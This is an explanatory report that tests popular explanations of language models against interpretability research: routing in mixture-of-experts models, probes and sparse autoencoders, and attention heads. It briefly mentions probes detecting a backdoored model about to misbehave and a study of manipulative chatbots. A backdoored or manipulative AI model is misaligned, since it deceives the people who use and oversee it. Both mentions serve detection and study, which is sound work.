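# Popular explanations of how language models work: how accurate they are and what they influence

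## What a folk explanation is, and the parts of a language model it describes

A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its weights) arranged in layers. It takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. Practitioners, meaning people who build, deploy, buy, audit or regulate language models as part of their work, seldom have reason to follow the arithmetic inside one. They rely on short accounts instead, for example that a router sends each question to a specialist, or that the model searches through possible solutions until one works. These are folk explanations, informal accounts of how a system works that people use to predict its behaviour and make decisions about it.

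Experts can give folk explanations too. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses "folk" to describe the manner of explaining, whatever the speaker's training, and points out that one researcher can hold a technical account and an informal one at the same time. Some famous slogans began as careful analogies. "A blurry JPEG of the Web" was a point about compression, and in Lin's view it became a folk theory only when people ignored that point and reused the phrase as a general description.

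Experts pass such accounts on when they teach, among other places. For the experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), the researchers wrote a script in which a narrator explains that language models "simply predict what word comes next". The line is short, easy to repeat correctly and true of the model's output, but it leaves out everything that determines which word the model predicts. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a browser tool that takes non-experts through a working model matrix by matrix, and it too states that each attention head "can focus on different aspects of the input". Explanations like these are hard to dislodge because they are short, teachable and partly true. People can also hold more than one account at a time. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative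 chatbot behaviour, participants credited the system with human-like reasoning while recognising that it was statistical.

Six folk explanations come up often enough to deserve a test:

- A mixture-of-experts model is a panel of subject specialists, and its router passes each question to the right one.
- Each attention head reads the text from its own perspective, one for grammar, say, and another for tone.
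- A model that reasons is searching through possible solutions, trying branches and backing out of the bad ones.
- A language model is autocomplete, the phone keyboard's word suggestions on a larger scale.
- A language model is a lookup table: the answer was somewhere in the training data and the model retrieves it.
- Safety training is a filter over an unchanged core, and someone could take the filter off.

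### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Cho and colleagues use GPT-2, which is old and small but similar enough to later models in structure to show the main steps. Suppose the input is "Data visualization empowers users to".

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Data" and "visualization" are one token each, while "empowers" is two, "em" and "powers". A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Barolo uses tokens to explain a well-known failure. Until recently, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they receive one or two token numbers instead of the string of letters.

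Each token number then picks out a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training has arranged these so that tokens from similar contexts have similar vectors. GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position in the sentence. From here on there is one running vector per token, and every layer adds something to it. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a standard layer as a sum:

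vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward part works on the vector after attention has updated it. The sum lets researchers ask how much any one component contributed to the result.

Attention is the step that moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the current token's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the current token's vector. Each layer runs many heads in parallel and sums their outputs. Barolo's example is the word "bank", which starts with the same vector in "I went to the river bank" and "I deposited money at the bank". By the last layer the two vectors differ greatly, because attention has added information from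 "river" to one and from "deposited" and "money" to the other.

The feed-forward network handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector into a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry (these entries are the "neurons"), and multiplies the result back down to the original length. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mostly routing and combining information, and the feed-forward part as often transforming it and retrieving facts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer contains many small networks called experts, though the name does not imply that each one specializes in a subject. A small component called the router scores the experts and picks a few for each token.

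After the last layer, the vector at the final token, "to", yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

Here s(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all candidate tokens j, and T is the temperature, which the user or the product sets. With five candidates and T = 0.5, Cho and colleagues' demonstration gives "visualize" a probability of 73.27%, "create" 15.69%, "see" 6.55%, and two other words a little over 2% each. The same scores at T = 1 would give "visualize" about 47%. At a far higher temperature, the five probabilities range only from 18.68% to 22.26%.

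The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, often after discarding unlikely tokens. A rule called top-p, with p = 0.4, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed 40%, which at the low temperature is "visualize" alone. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the input and repeats the process. A model writes all its text this way, including a reasoning trace, the text before its final answer.

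### Training, and the product around the model

Developers set the weights in stages, of which pretraining is by far the largest. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Most of the text comes from the web. Barolo puts the web's share at 85.3% for Dolma, a fully published collection of three trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on a much smaller set of worked examples, such as questions with good answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as drawing out and formatting abilities more than teaching new ones.

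Reinforcement learning doesn't use fixed targets. The model generates its own text, a reward function scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring text more likely. It looks for the weights θ that maximise E[R(x)], the average reward R over texts x that the model produces. The reward may represent human preferences or something a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. So "trained to predict the next word" accurately describes pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, even though the finished model still produces one token at a time. Lin stresses that every stage changes the same set of weights.

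After training, the weights stay fixed during ordinary use. Customers use a product built around them, which has hidden instructions and filters on inputs and outputs, and may also include a search engine, a code runner and stored notes about the customer. Software treats some of the model's output as commands, runs the search or the program, and adds the result to the next input. Such tools can greatly improve a model's abilities. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

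People most easily confuse the model with the product when it comes to memory. Lin separates information in the weights, which is a lossy compression of the training data; information in the context, which is the text in the current input; and outside storage, such as logs, user profiles and document databases. When a chatbot brings up a birthday from last month, its weights normally haven't changed to include it. The product stored the date and put it back into the input. Similarly, "it looks up the answer" can describe a product with a search engine correctly but the model inside it poorly.

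### How researchers test a claim about mechanism

Interpretability research studies what the internal parts of a trained model compute. The most basic method is to run many texts through the model and record when a given part is active. A neuron that is strongly active on "blue" and close to zero elsewhere would be a good candidate for a "blue" neuron. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they serve several unrelated functions, and a researcher who looks at only a few dozen examples can easily find one function and miss the others. Observation also doesn't show whether the activity affects the output.

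A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact off a model's internal activity, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activity contains that information in some form. This can be enough for practical purposes. Barez and colleagues describe simple probes that detected when a model with a planted backdoor was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a standard measure of detection (the area under the ROC curve). But a probe's success does not establish that the model uses the information, and it may not even reflect anything the model learned. One safeguard is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe, since a classifier flexible enough to fit random labels could fit nearly anything.

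*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that interpretability methods can produce positive results even in a model that has learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar experiment on a language model with random weights. A probe trained on the model's activity as it processed 300 sentences from film reviews predicted the reviewers' sentiment with nontrivial accuracy. Presumably the random model preserves enough information about the wording for the probe to use. The paper recommends running every analysis on a randomised model as well and checking how much of the finding remains.

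Ablation goes further because it changes the model. Researchers switch off a part, by setting its activity to zero or to an average value, and see how the behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as one minus the ratio of performance with the part off to performance with it on. If a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, and 20% once a certain head is off, that head scores 0.75. They also ask researchers to run the same test on random parts of equal size, to test whether the part can support the behaviour with everything else switched off, and to check performance on unrelated tasks. The last check keeps researchers from calling something "the part for" one behaviour when removing it damages everything.

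If ablating part of a network leaves its behaviour unchanged, that is only weak evidence that the part was not being used. Networks often contain several routes to the same output, so when one is removed, another may compensate. Because of this redundancy, researchers can sometimes find two incompatible explanations of the same behaviour that both pass a causal test.

Polysemantic neurons have led many researchers to a different unit, the feature: a direction in a model's internal activity that stands for one recognisable thing, such as a language or a rhyme sound. The usual explanation for why neurons and features fail to line up is superposition, the storing of more features than there are parts to hold them, so that features share parts. A case with two neurons and three features shows how this can work. Draw the activity of the two neurons as a point on a plane, and let the features be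 three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart:

- French text: (1, 0)
- a rhyme on "-it": (−0.5, 0.87)
- an open bracket: (−0.5, −0.87)

When only "French" is present, the activity is (1, 0). This measures 1 along the French arrow and −0.5 along each of the other two, which the network can treat as absent by ignoring negative values. Three features thus fit into two neurons, but the first neuron responds to all three. This method depends on features being rare, because when all three are present at once, the arrows cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a great many directions that barely interfere with each other. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

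Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each vector of model activity as a sum of a few of them. Its training balances reproducing the original vector closely against using as few dictionary entries as possible. Researchers then read the texts on which an entry is active and give it a label. The method has produced millions of candidate features, and some of them change a model's behaviour as expected when researchers turn them up or down.

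The dictionary may not match what is really there, even when the autoencoder scores well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from 3,200 known features packed into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four autoencoder designs they tried reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. On activity from a real model, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had frozen or nearly frozen one component at random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits. Heap, Lawson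 and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead, and in many settings the autoencoders' scores hardly changed.

Features also have smaller problems. Barez and colleagues report that two training runs from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. A feature for "starts with S" may also not activate on the word "short", because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. I don't conclude from any of this that features are imaginary.

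Features can still be real, but a readable label is weak evidence until someone has changed the feature it describes and seen the model's behaviour change with it.

### Four questions for a folk explanation

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a strict bar for a mechanistic explanation: propose what the internal variables are, derive a prediction from them, then intervene on the model to test it. Attention maps, written rationales and probes count only as clues. No folk explanation would pass as reverse engineering, and failing all six on that ground would teach nobody much. Four questions grade them more usefully:

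1. What does the explanation get right?
2. What does it predict?
3. Does the prediction survive when researchers intervene on the model?
4. Which practical inference breaks if the explanation is wrong?

The most useful way to distinguish an explanation from its rivals is to ask what it predicts. If the experts in a mixture-of-experts model are subject specialists, biology texts should go to one set of experts and legal texts to another. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) proposes instead that an expert handles a narrow operation, such as closing brackets in LaTeX code. In that case, the choice of expert should depend more on the operation needed than on the subject of the text.

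The description of temperature as a "creativity" control, which Cho and colleagues mention, is a minor folk explanation that can serve as a test case. It is partly right, because a higher temperature does give more varied text. It also predicts that raising the temperature will bring out ideas the model would otherwise not have had. Testing this takes one movement of a slider, and the softmax formula already determines the effect on the next token. The model's scores and their order stay the same, so "visualize" remains the most likely word at every temperature but is chosen less often as the temperature rises. A team that raises the temperature in the hope of better ideas is wrongly inferring that the extra variety comes from a new source. It comes from more frequent draws of words that the model had already scored lower.

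The evidence on whether practitioners act on inferences like that one comes from surveys, experiments and the wording of contracts and rules. It is much weaker than the evidence from measurements inside models.

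## Experts as topic specialists: what measurements of routing show

Some introductory texts for practitioners describe a mixture-of-experts model as a panel of subject specialists. NVIDIA's glossary describes dedicated "brains" for different types of problem, and IBM's explainer gives a similar account. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) also describes this idea before testing it, giving the example of a model in which one expert processes medical text and supplies medical knowledge, another generates mathematics, and another writes stories or translates Romance languages.

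If experts are topic specialists, the topic of a text should predict which experts process it, and each expert should have an identifiable topic. Measurements support a weak version of the first prediction and mostly contradict the second. Much of the disagreement in the research literature comes from treating the two predictions as one.

### What a router computes

A router holds one row of weights for each expert. It multiplies the token's current vector, entry by entry, with an expert's row and adds up the products, and the sum is that expert's score. Softmax turns the experts' scores into weights. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

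layer output = Σ g(i) · E(i)(x)

Here x is the token's vector, E(i)(x) is expert i's output for it, g(i) is that expert's weight, and the sum runs over the k chosen experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, the scores for one token are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and k is two. The layer uses A and B for this token and ignores C and D. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, A gets a weight of 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), about 0.73, and B gets about 0.27. As Do, Le and Tran (2026) explain in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, other models apply softmax to all four scores before they discard any. This selects the same two experts, but A's weight is then 0.61 and B's is 0.22, unless the model rescales them to add up to one.

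This process repeats at every layer and for every token, including the tokens that the model writes. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that most of the studies below examine, has 48 such layers with 128 experts each and uses eight per token. One token therefore passes through 384 experts, and each layer can choose its eight in more than a trillion ways. Each router receives a single vector rather than the whole question. This vector reflects the token itself and whatever attention has added from the text before it. It may include information about the topic, along with grammar, formatting and the word that is likely to come next.

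Usually, no single expert dominates the result. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) reports routing weights for three models that process both images and text. On medical, mathematical and satellite material, the top-ranked expert's average share of the weight never exceeded half, and the weight was spread over the chosen experts in much the same way in each domain.

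Training adds a pressure of its own. Without intervention, a model tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others undertrained. Developers counter this with load balancing, usually an extra penalty that grows as the experts' shares of the work become more unequal. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyse a simplified version:

penalty = Σ (average weight of expert i over the batch − 1/E)²

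The sum runs over all E experts, so with four experts each should average 0.25. Although the formula doesn't include topics, the penalty can discourage experts from specializing in them. If a batch of training text is mostly legal, a single legal expert would take far more than its 0.25 share, so the penalty pushes legal tokens to the other three. Lasy and colleagues give this as one of two reasons to doubt that each expert will specialize in a subject, and they expect it to matter most when batches are small. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite an earlier experiment consistent with this, in which a model trained with balancing over small batches used the same experts for texts on different topics.

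They also derive how the penalty affects the router. Each token's vector can be split into a part that all tokens share and a part of its own. A router that nearly minimises the penalty must give the shared part almost the same score for every expert. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change which experts the router chooses, so the shared part no longer affects the choice. In a batch on a single subject, the shared part presumably includes the subject. The proof assumes small scores, and real training combines the penalty with the main objective, so the effect should only be partial. In gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model trained with such a penalty, the router did suppress the shared part in the later layers. They saw no such pattern in models that balance their experts by other means.

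### From Mixtral to feature clusters

In 2024 the developers of Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer, two of them active, checked whether its experts specialized by topic. To their surprise, they found no "obvious patterns in the assignment of experts based on the topic" (quoted by Lasy and colleagues). Mixtral may be unusual. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that its experts began as copies of one already trained network, which would have kept them similar. They also point to reports on two other open models, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, where texts from different domains used markedly different sets of experts.

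Lasy and colleagues tested whether an expert specialises in neighbouring topics, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, or in a scattered collection. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activity of gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B into features, and for each expert they picked the 20 features that best predict whether the router will choose it. A language model described each feature in words, and an algorithm grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

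An expert with a single topic should have all 20 of its features in one cluster. If the 20 features were scattered at random across the 50 clusters, they would occupy about 16.6 of them on average, or 50 × (1 − (49/50)^20). Experts' features actually occupied an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, each at the deepest layer tested. One expert responded to C preprocessor directives and also to spices and herbs, and another to medical conditions and to electronic components.

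Pairing unrelated subjects, such as code and recipes, in one expert may be efficient. The two seldom appear in the same passage, so the expert can handle both with little risk of confusing them, much as rare features can share neurons. This is the team's other reason for doubting that each expert specializes in a single subject.

Eleven clusters is closer to chance than to one, but one is a strict standard. Even with only 50 clusters for the whole language, a real medical expert might occupy three or four. The method also depends on sparse autoencoders, which have the weaknesses that Korznikov and colleagues found. But a second test by Lasy and colleagues points to the same conclusion. They had one language model write a description of each expert and another use it to predict whether the expert would be active in unseen passages. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1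 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Descriptions that drew on 45 features scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, while lists of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34. Answering "active" every time would have scored 0.26. The most accurate descriptions of experts are therefore long and miscellaneous, and predictions based on them still contain many errors.

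Herbst and colleagues, who propose that experts perform narrow operations, found clearer patterns. For every expert in selected layers of three models, they collected the 20 passages in which the expert changed a token's vector most, and asked a language model for a one-sentence label. Besides the expert that closes LaTeX brackets, they found one in an early layer of OLMoE that completes chemical names such as "glutamine", and one in ERNIE that continues phrases after "and". A few experts came close to specializing in a subject. One in OLMoE worked mostly on patents and legal documents, one in Qwen3 on the provinces and counties of Iran, and one on the rules of Dungeons & Dragons. Most of these roles are far narrower than what a buyer would call a specialism.

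Most of the labels scored above 0.8 on the same F1 measure, but on an easier test. The test used ten passages in which the expert was strongly active and ten in which it wasn't, so answering "active" every time would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues repeated the labelling procedure and tested the resulting labels on passages, only 15% of which were positive. The labels scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, and 19% of the OLMoE labels scored zero. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the instructions to the judging model also differed. The results suggest that a label can describe an expert well at its most active and still cover little of its ordinary activity.

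Herbst and colleagues also wrote new sentences to test the labels. For one expert they used "We need to address the elephant in the room", expecting the expert to be active on the second "the" and raise the score of "room". In OLMoE, the router consistently chose the labelled experts on the sentences meant for them, and only about a fifth of the time on sentences meant for others. This supports the labels as accounts of when an expert is active, but nobody switched the experts off to see whether the model needed them.

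Their last argument is that experts in late layers specialize in small tasks rather than broad subjects. They grouped the vocabulary at several levels of detail, from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 fine ones, and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with fine clusters. Part of the gap is arithmetic, though, because finer categories tend to increase any measure of this kind.

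### Similar vectors, similar experts

Some link between topic and routing is unavoidable. A router only multiplies and adds, so two tokens with nearly the same vector get nearly the same scores and mostly the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from a simple bound:

distance between two tokens' scores ≤ c × distance between their vectors

Here c is the largest factor by which the router can stretch any vector. Concentrating on the directions in which the vectors of real text vary most tightens the bound. In five models, tokens with close vectors did get close scores, but tokens with very different vectors sometimes got similar scores too.

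The same pattern held for whole passages. The team compared 100 passages of general web text with 100 of mathematics. Pairs from different collections had less similar vectors than pairs from the same one, and across all the pairs, those with less similar vectors tended to use less similar sets of experts. On this account, experts do specialise by topic, but indirectly, because the rest of the model arranges its vectors partly by topic and the router's choices reflect some of that arrangement.

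Finer comparisons give less support to the idea that experts specialize by topic. The team took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 mathematics competition problems and recorded which experts processed them. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, which was no more than the overlap between one model's solutions to two different problems. This is evidence against experts for particular kinds of problem, but not against an expert for mathematics as a whole, because all 30 problems were mathematical.

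Routing can also depend on whether the model is reading or writing. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used the same experts to read a hard exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, so the routing in those layers did not reveal the prompts' topics. The patterns separated only as the model wrote its answer to the exam question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect this is due to the fixed format in which gpt-oss begins its replies, and a model without reasoning training showed no comparable effect.

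Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains and ranked the experts in each by average routing weight. In all three models they studied (OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), the leading experts for any two domains were mostly the same. On average, 87% of the experts on at least one of the two lists were on both. Within each layer, a core of two to five experts, which they call a standing committee, took a large share of the weight in nearly every domain. The highest share was 70.5%, for four of the 64 experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In a middle layer of OLMoE, two experts took about 30%. The core experts responded to words such as "which", "suppose" and "the", while technical terms went to many different experts.

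The 70.5% figure may partly reflect the committee's role in answering multiple-choice questions. By default, the team read the routing weights only at the last token of each question, and exam prompts often end the same way whatever the subject. The four experts' share is probably lower on other tokens, since load balancing would have failed badly if they took 70% of the weight on every token.

Wang, Xu and colleagues did intervene, switching off the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model had lost something more general than knowledge of a subject. The result shows that these experts matter, but the team acknowledges that it didn't switch off random groups of experts for comparison. Removing the most heavily used parts of any model would probably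 damage it.

### The case for specialists

Do and colleagues answer the question in their title with a yes, and they base it on an intervention. They first estimated which tokens in a set of mathematics questions matter most to the model's predictions. Then they scored each expert:

score = how often the expert is active on mathematics × (important share of its tokens − unimportant share)

Multiplying the router's weight for the highest-scoring expert by three raised accuracy on mathematics in all ten models, which ranged from 3.8 billion to 120 billion parameters, with gains of 3% to 45%. In a larger test on four of the models, boosting about 1% of the experts for mathematics, biology, physics and chemistry in turn produced average gains of 1.5 to 14.5 percentage points. The largest single gain was in chemistry, where gpt-oss-120b went from 50.2% to 79.2%.

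Gains of that size from such a small adjustment are hard to dismiss, but they may not reveal subject specialists, because the score does not compare subjects. If an expert is active on 20% of the tokens in mathematics questions, and 70% of the tokens it processes there are important, it scores 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.08. If it behaves the same way on biology and law, it also scores 0.08 on each of those and could count as a specialist in all three.

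Do and colleagues compare their method with the unmodified models, another steering method and fine-tuning. Boosting experts at random, or boosting the biology experts on mathematics questions, would have been a more telling test. In their worked example, the unmodified gpt-oss-20b got stuck in more than 20 numerical guesses, and the boosted version did not. This allows a different explanation for the gains, because an expert that helps a model out of such loops would raise scores in any subject. The results are also sensitive to the number of experts boosted. On biology questions, boosting five or ten experts in gpt-oss-20b lowered accuracy from 76.4% to about 73%, while boosting 20 raised it to 78.7%.

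The clearest support for the idea that experts are specialists comes from language. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the same passages through four models in English and in translation into 12 other languages, so differences in routing had to come from the language. In the first and last layers, the other languages used different experts from English. In the middle layers, they shared many more experts with English, at least when the model could handle the language at all. The more closely a language's routing in the middle layers resembled that of English, the better the model understood the language.

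Subjects showed a weaker, opposite pattern, with routing for mathematics and medicine differing most from general text in the middle layers. Bandarkar and colleagues identified individual specialists by subtracting how often an expert was active on general text from how often it was active on the material being tested. With a threshold of 30 percentage points, no expert in any of the four models counted as a specialist in both a subject and languages other than English.

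They then boosted the experts that the models used for mathematics in English while the models solved mathematics problems in ten other languages. Mathematics scores rose by 1.4 to 2.6 points on average, and medicine scores by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Results got worse when the same adjustment was made outside the middle layers, and generally also when adjustments were poorly chosen. These comparisons make the test better controlled than the one by Do and colleagues, though its effect was smaller. The specialists were also scarce. In Qwen3, the mathematics intervention involved 22 of the 3,584 experts in the layers concerned.

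The most detailed evidence comes from individual neurons inside the experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored every neuron in the experts of six models by the size of its contribution to the layer's output. They used nine groups of text, covering chat, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, and took the top 6.25% of neurons for each group in each layer. Two separate samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different groups and about 6% for random sets. Vocabulary explains only part of the difference, since 74% to 91% of the gap remained when the team counted only the few tokens that occur in every sample.

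The neurons for one kind of text are in experts that also serve other kinds, but they are spread unevenly. Zhou and colleagues looked at neurons that were in the top set for only one kind of text. For each kind, 13% to 23% of experts held a disproportionate number of these neurons, and together held 66% to 83% of them. The router also sent these experts a larger share of the tokens from their own kind of text than from the others, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

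Switching off the top 10% of neurons for code reduced scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in all six models, one of which had scored 98% on one of the tests. Switching off a random 10% never lowered a score on any test by more than 16 points, so the effect depended on which neurons were removed, not just how many. However, the team tested each damaged model only on tasks from the matching domain. Of the top 6.25% of neurons for a group, between 60% and 72% were also top neurons for some other group, so removing the "code neurons" may have damaged many other abilities too.

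### How the findings fit together

Separating the two predictions resolves several of these apparent conflicts. An expert can be more active on one subject than on others even though that subject is a small part of what it processes. Suppose an expert is active on 30% of mathematical tokens and 10% of all others, in text that is 5% mathematics. Out of 1,000 tokens, it processes 15 mathematical ones and 95 others, so mathematics is about 14% of its total. Bandarkar and colleagues start from the subject, and their approach would correctly identify this as a mathematics expert. Lasy and colleagues start from the expert and list everything that activates it, which would correctly show a mixture of subjects. They make the same point about an expert that is often active on Spanish, noting that Spanish would still be a small part of what it processes.

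Results also depend on whether researchers measure neurons or whole experts. Neurons for medicine can cluster in certain experts, but each of those experts also holds neurons for code and chat. Averaged over a whole expert, the medical preference may look faint, as it did to the developers of Mixtral. This is compatible with the committee that Wang, Xu and colleagues describe, a few experts that are used heavily in every domain, because the remaining experts can still have weaker preferences.

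"Domain" also covers very different things. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets will look like a mathematics specialist to anyone who sorts texts by subject, because mathematicians write in LaTeX. Similarly, the expert that completes chemical names will look like a chemistry specialist. The format of a task can also be mistaken for its subject. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice and free-form texts within the same category, such as medicine, the top neurons for the two formats overlapped by only 35%, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. Language is the broadest of these categories and changes nearly every token, which may be why it affects routing most clearly.

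Most of the evidence on both sides comes from observing which experts were active, rather than from intervening on them. The interventions show that certain experts or neurons matter to a task, and in the tests by Bandarkar and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, the effect depended on choosing the right ones. None of these studies reports that switching off one expert ruins performance on one subject and leaves the others intact, the result that would best support the claim that experts are topic specialists.

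### Grading the story

The idea that experts specialize by topic is partly right. Models route different kinds of text to different mixtures of experts, most clearly when the language changes, and a few experts are used much more for one subject than for others. The claim that "some experts are used more for mathematics" is accurate as a description of averages over many tokens.

The popular explanation's stronger prediction, that each expert has a topic, fails in the models where researchers have tested it directly. The router in a mixture-of-experts model does not read a question and forward it to one specialist. Intervention experiments support only the weaker claim that boosting or removing the right parts of a model affects some tasks more than an arbitrary change would. All of these studies used open models, most of them small by current standards, and routing in the leading closed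 models could differ. Experts may also become easier to characterise as their number grows. Herbst and colleagues found cleaner neurons and more reliable labels in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts per token, and Lasy and colleagues cite work in which routing became more interpretable with a much larger number of experts.

The inference most likely to go wrong in practice is that knowledge of a subject sits in one expert. A safety team that deletes "the chemistry expert" to remove dangerous knowledge would probably leave much of that knowledge in other experts, and would damage unrelated abilities that rely on the deleted one. An auditor who treats a log of expert choices as a record of which specialist handled a case would misread it, because those choices also reflect grammar, answer format and brackets. Removing experts can still be useful when someone tests the result.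 Lasy and colleagues cite a study that discarded half of a model's experts and kept most of its quality at writing code. The study shows which experts the model can do without when writing code, but not what else those experts did.

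## Attention heads as perspectives: what studies of single heads show

Courses often describe the attention heads in a layer as different views of the same sentence. Purdue University's *Notebook 2*, a teaching page on transformers, uses the slogan "One softmax = one perspective" and adds that one head might track syntax while another tracks similarity of meaning. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, compare the heads to experts reading the same text, one for grammar, one for reference and one for meaning. The tutorial *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) uses the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired". Linking "it" to "animal" takes some grammar, the knowledge that streets don't get tired, and a connection across several words, and the tutorial assigns such tasks to different heads.

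Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues made a narrower claim in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. They wrote that several heads let a model use "information from different representation subspaces at different positions", which is difficult for a single head because it averages. A subspace is a set of directions in a token's vector, and it need not match grammar or anything else a person would name. Averaging is a problem because a head that puts half its weight on "animal" and half on "tired" copies a blend of the two, while two heads can copy each one separately.

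The same paper also encouraged the popular explanation. After inspecting attention maps from a translation model, the team wrote that heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks", many of them apparently related to sentence structure, and presented a handful of pictures as evidence.

In the popular version, each head also has a single role that stays the same from text to text and that a person could name. If this were true, a few example sentences would be enough to identify a head's role, and removing the grammar head would damage grammar.

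### Where a head looks and what it copies

Vaswani and colleagues define attention with one equation:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one row per token, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. QKᵀ contains the score of every query against every key. Dividing by √d keeps vectors with many entries from producing very large scores, which would slow down training.

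In the equation, the queries and keys determine which tokens the head attends to. The values, together with a matrix that writes the result back into the current token's vector, determine what it copies from them.

Take the text "Harry Potter Harry", with one token per word, and a head with d = 4. Suppose the query at the last token is (2, 0, 1, 0) and the keys are:

- first "Harry": (0, 1, 0, 1)
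- "Potter": (3, 0, 0, 1)
- second "Harry": (1, 0, 0, 2)

To score each key, we multiply its entries by the matching entries of the query and add up the products, which gives 0, 6 and 2. Dividing by √4 gives 0, 3 and 1, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.042, 0.844 and 0.114, so most of the weight goes to "Potter".

Suppose each value has two entries, where the first raises the score of "Potter" as the next word and the second raises the score of "Harry". The value at "Potter" is (1, 0), and the value at each "Harry" is (0, 1). The weighted average is (0.844, 0.156), so the head makes the model more likely to write "Potter".

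If every value had the opposite sign, the attention weights would be the same, and so would any picture of them. But the output would be (−0.844, −0.156), and the head would make the model less likely to predict "Potter". Some real heads work this way. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes "copy suppression", in which a head attends to an earlier word and makes the model less likely to repeat it.

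### Induction heads

The head in the example is modeled on an induction head, one of the best-understood kinds. When a text contains A followed by B, and then A again, an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises the score of B. It depends on an earlier head, which adds to the vector at "Potter" the information that the previous token was "Harry". The 3 in the key for "Potter" stands for that information.

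He and colleagues measured how much each of the 144 heads in Pythia-160M, a small open model, contributes to this behaviour. They switched off one head at a time and tracked the effect on the model's prediction. One head scored 4.00 on their scale, and the next highest scored 0.89. So a single head can have a role that people can name and confirm by intervention, which is necessary for the perspectives explanation to be accurate.

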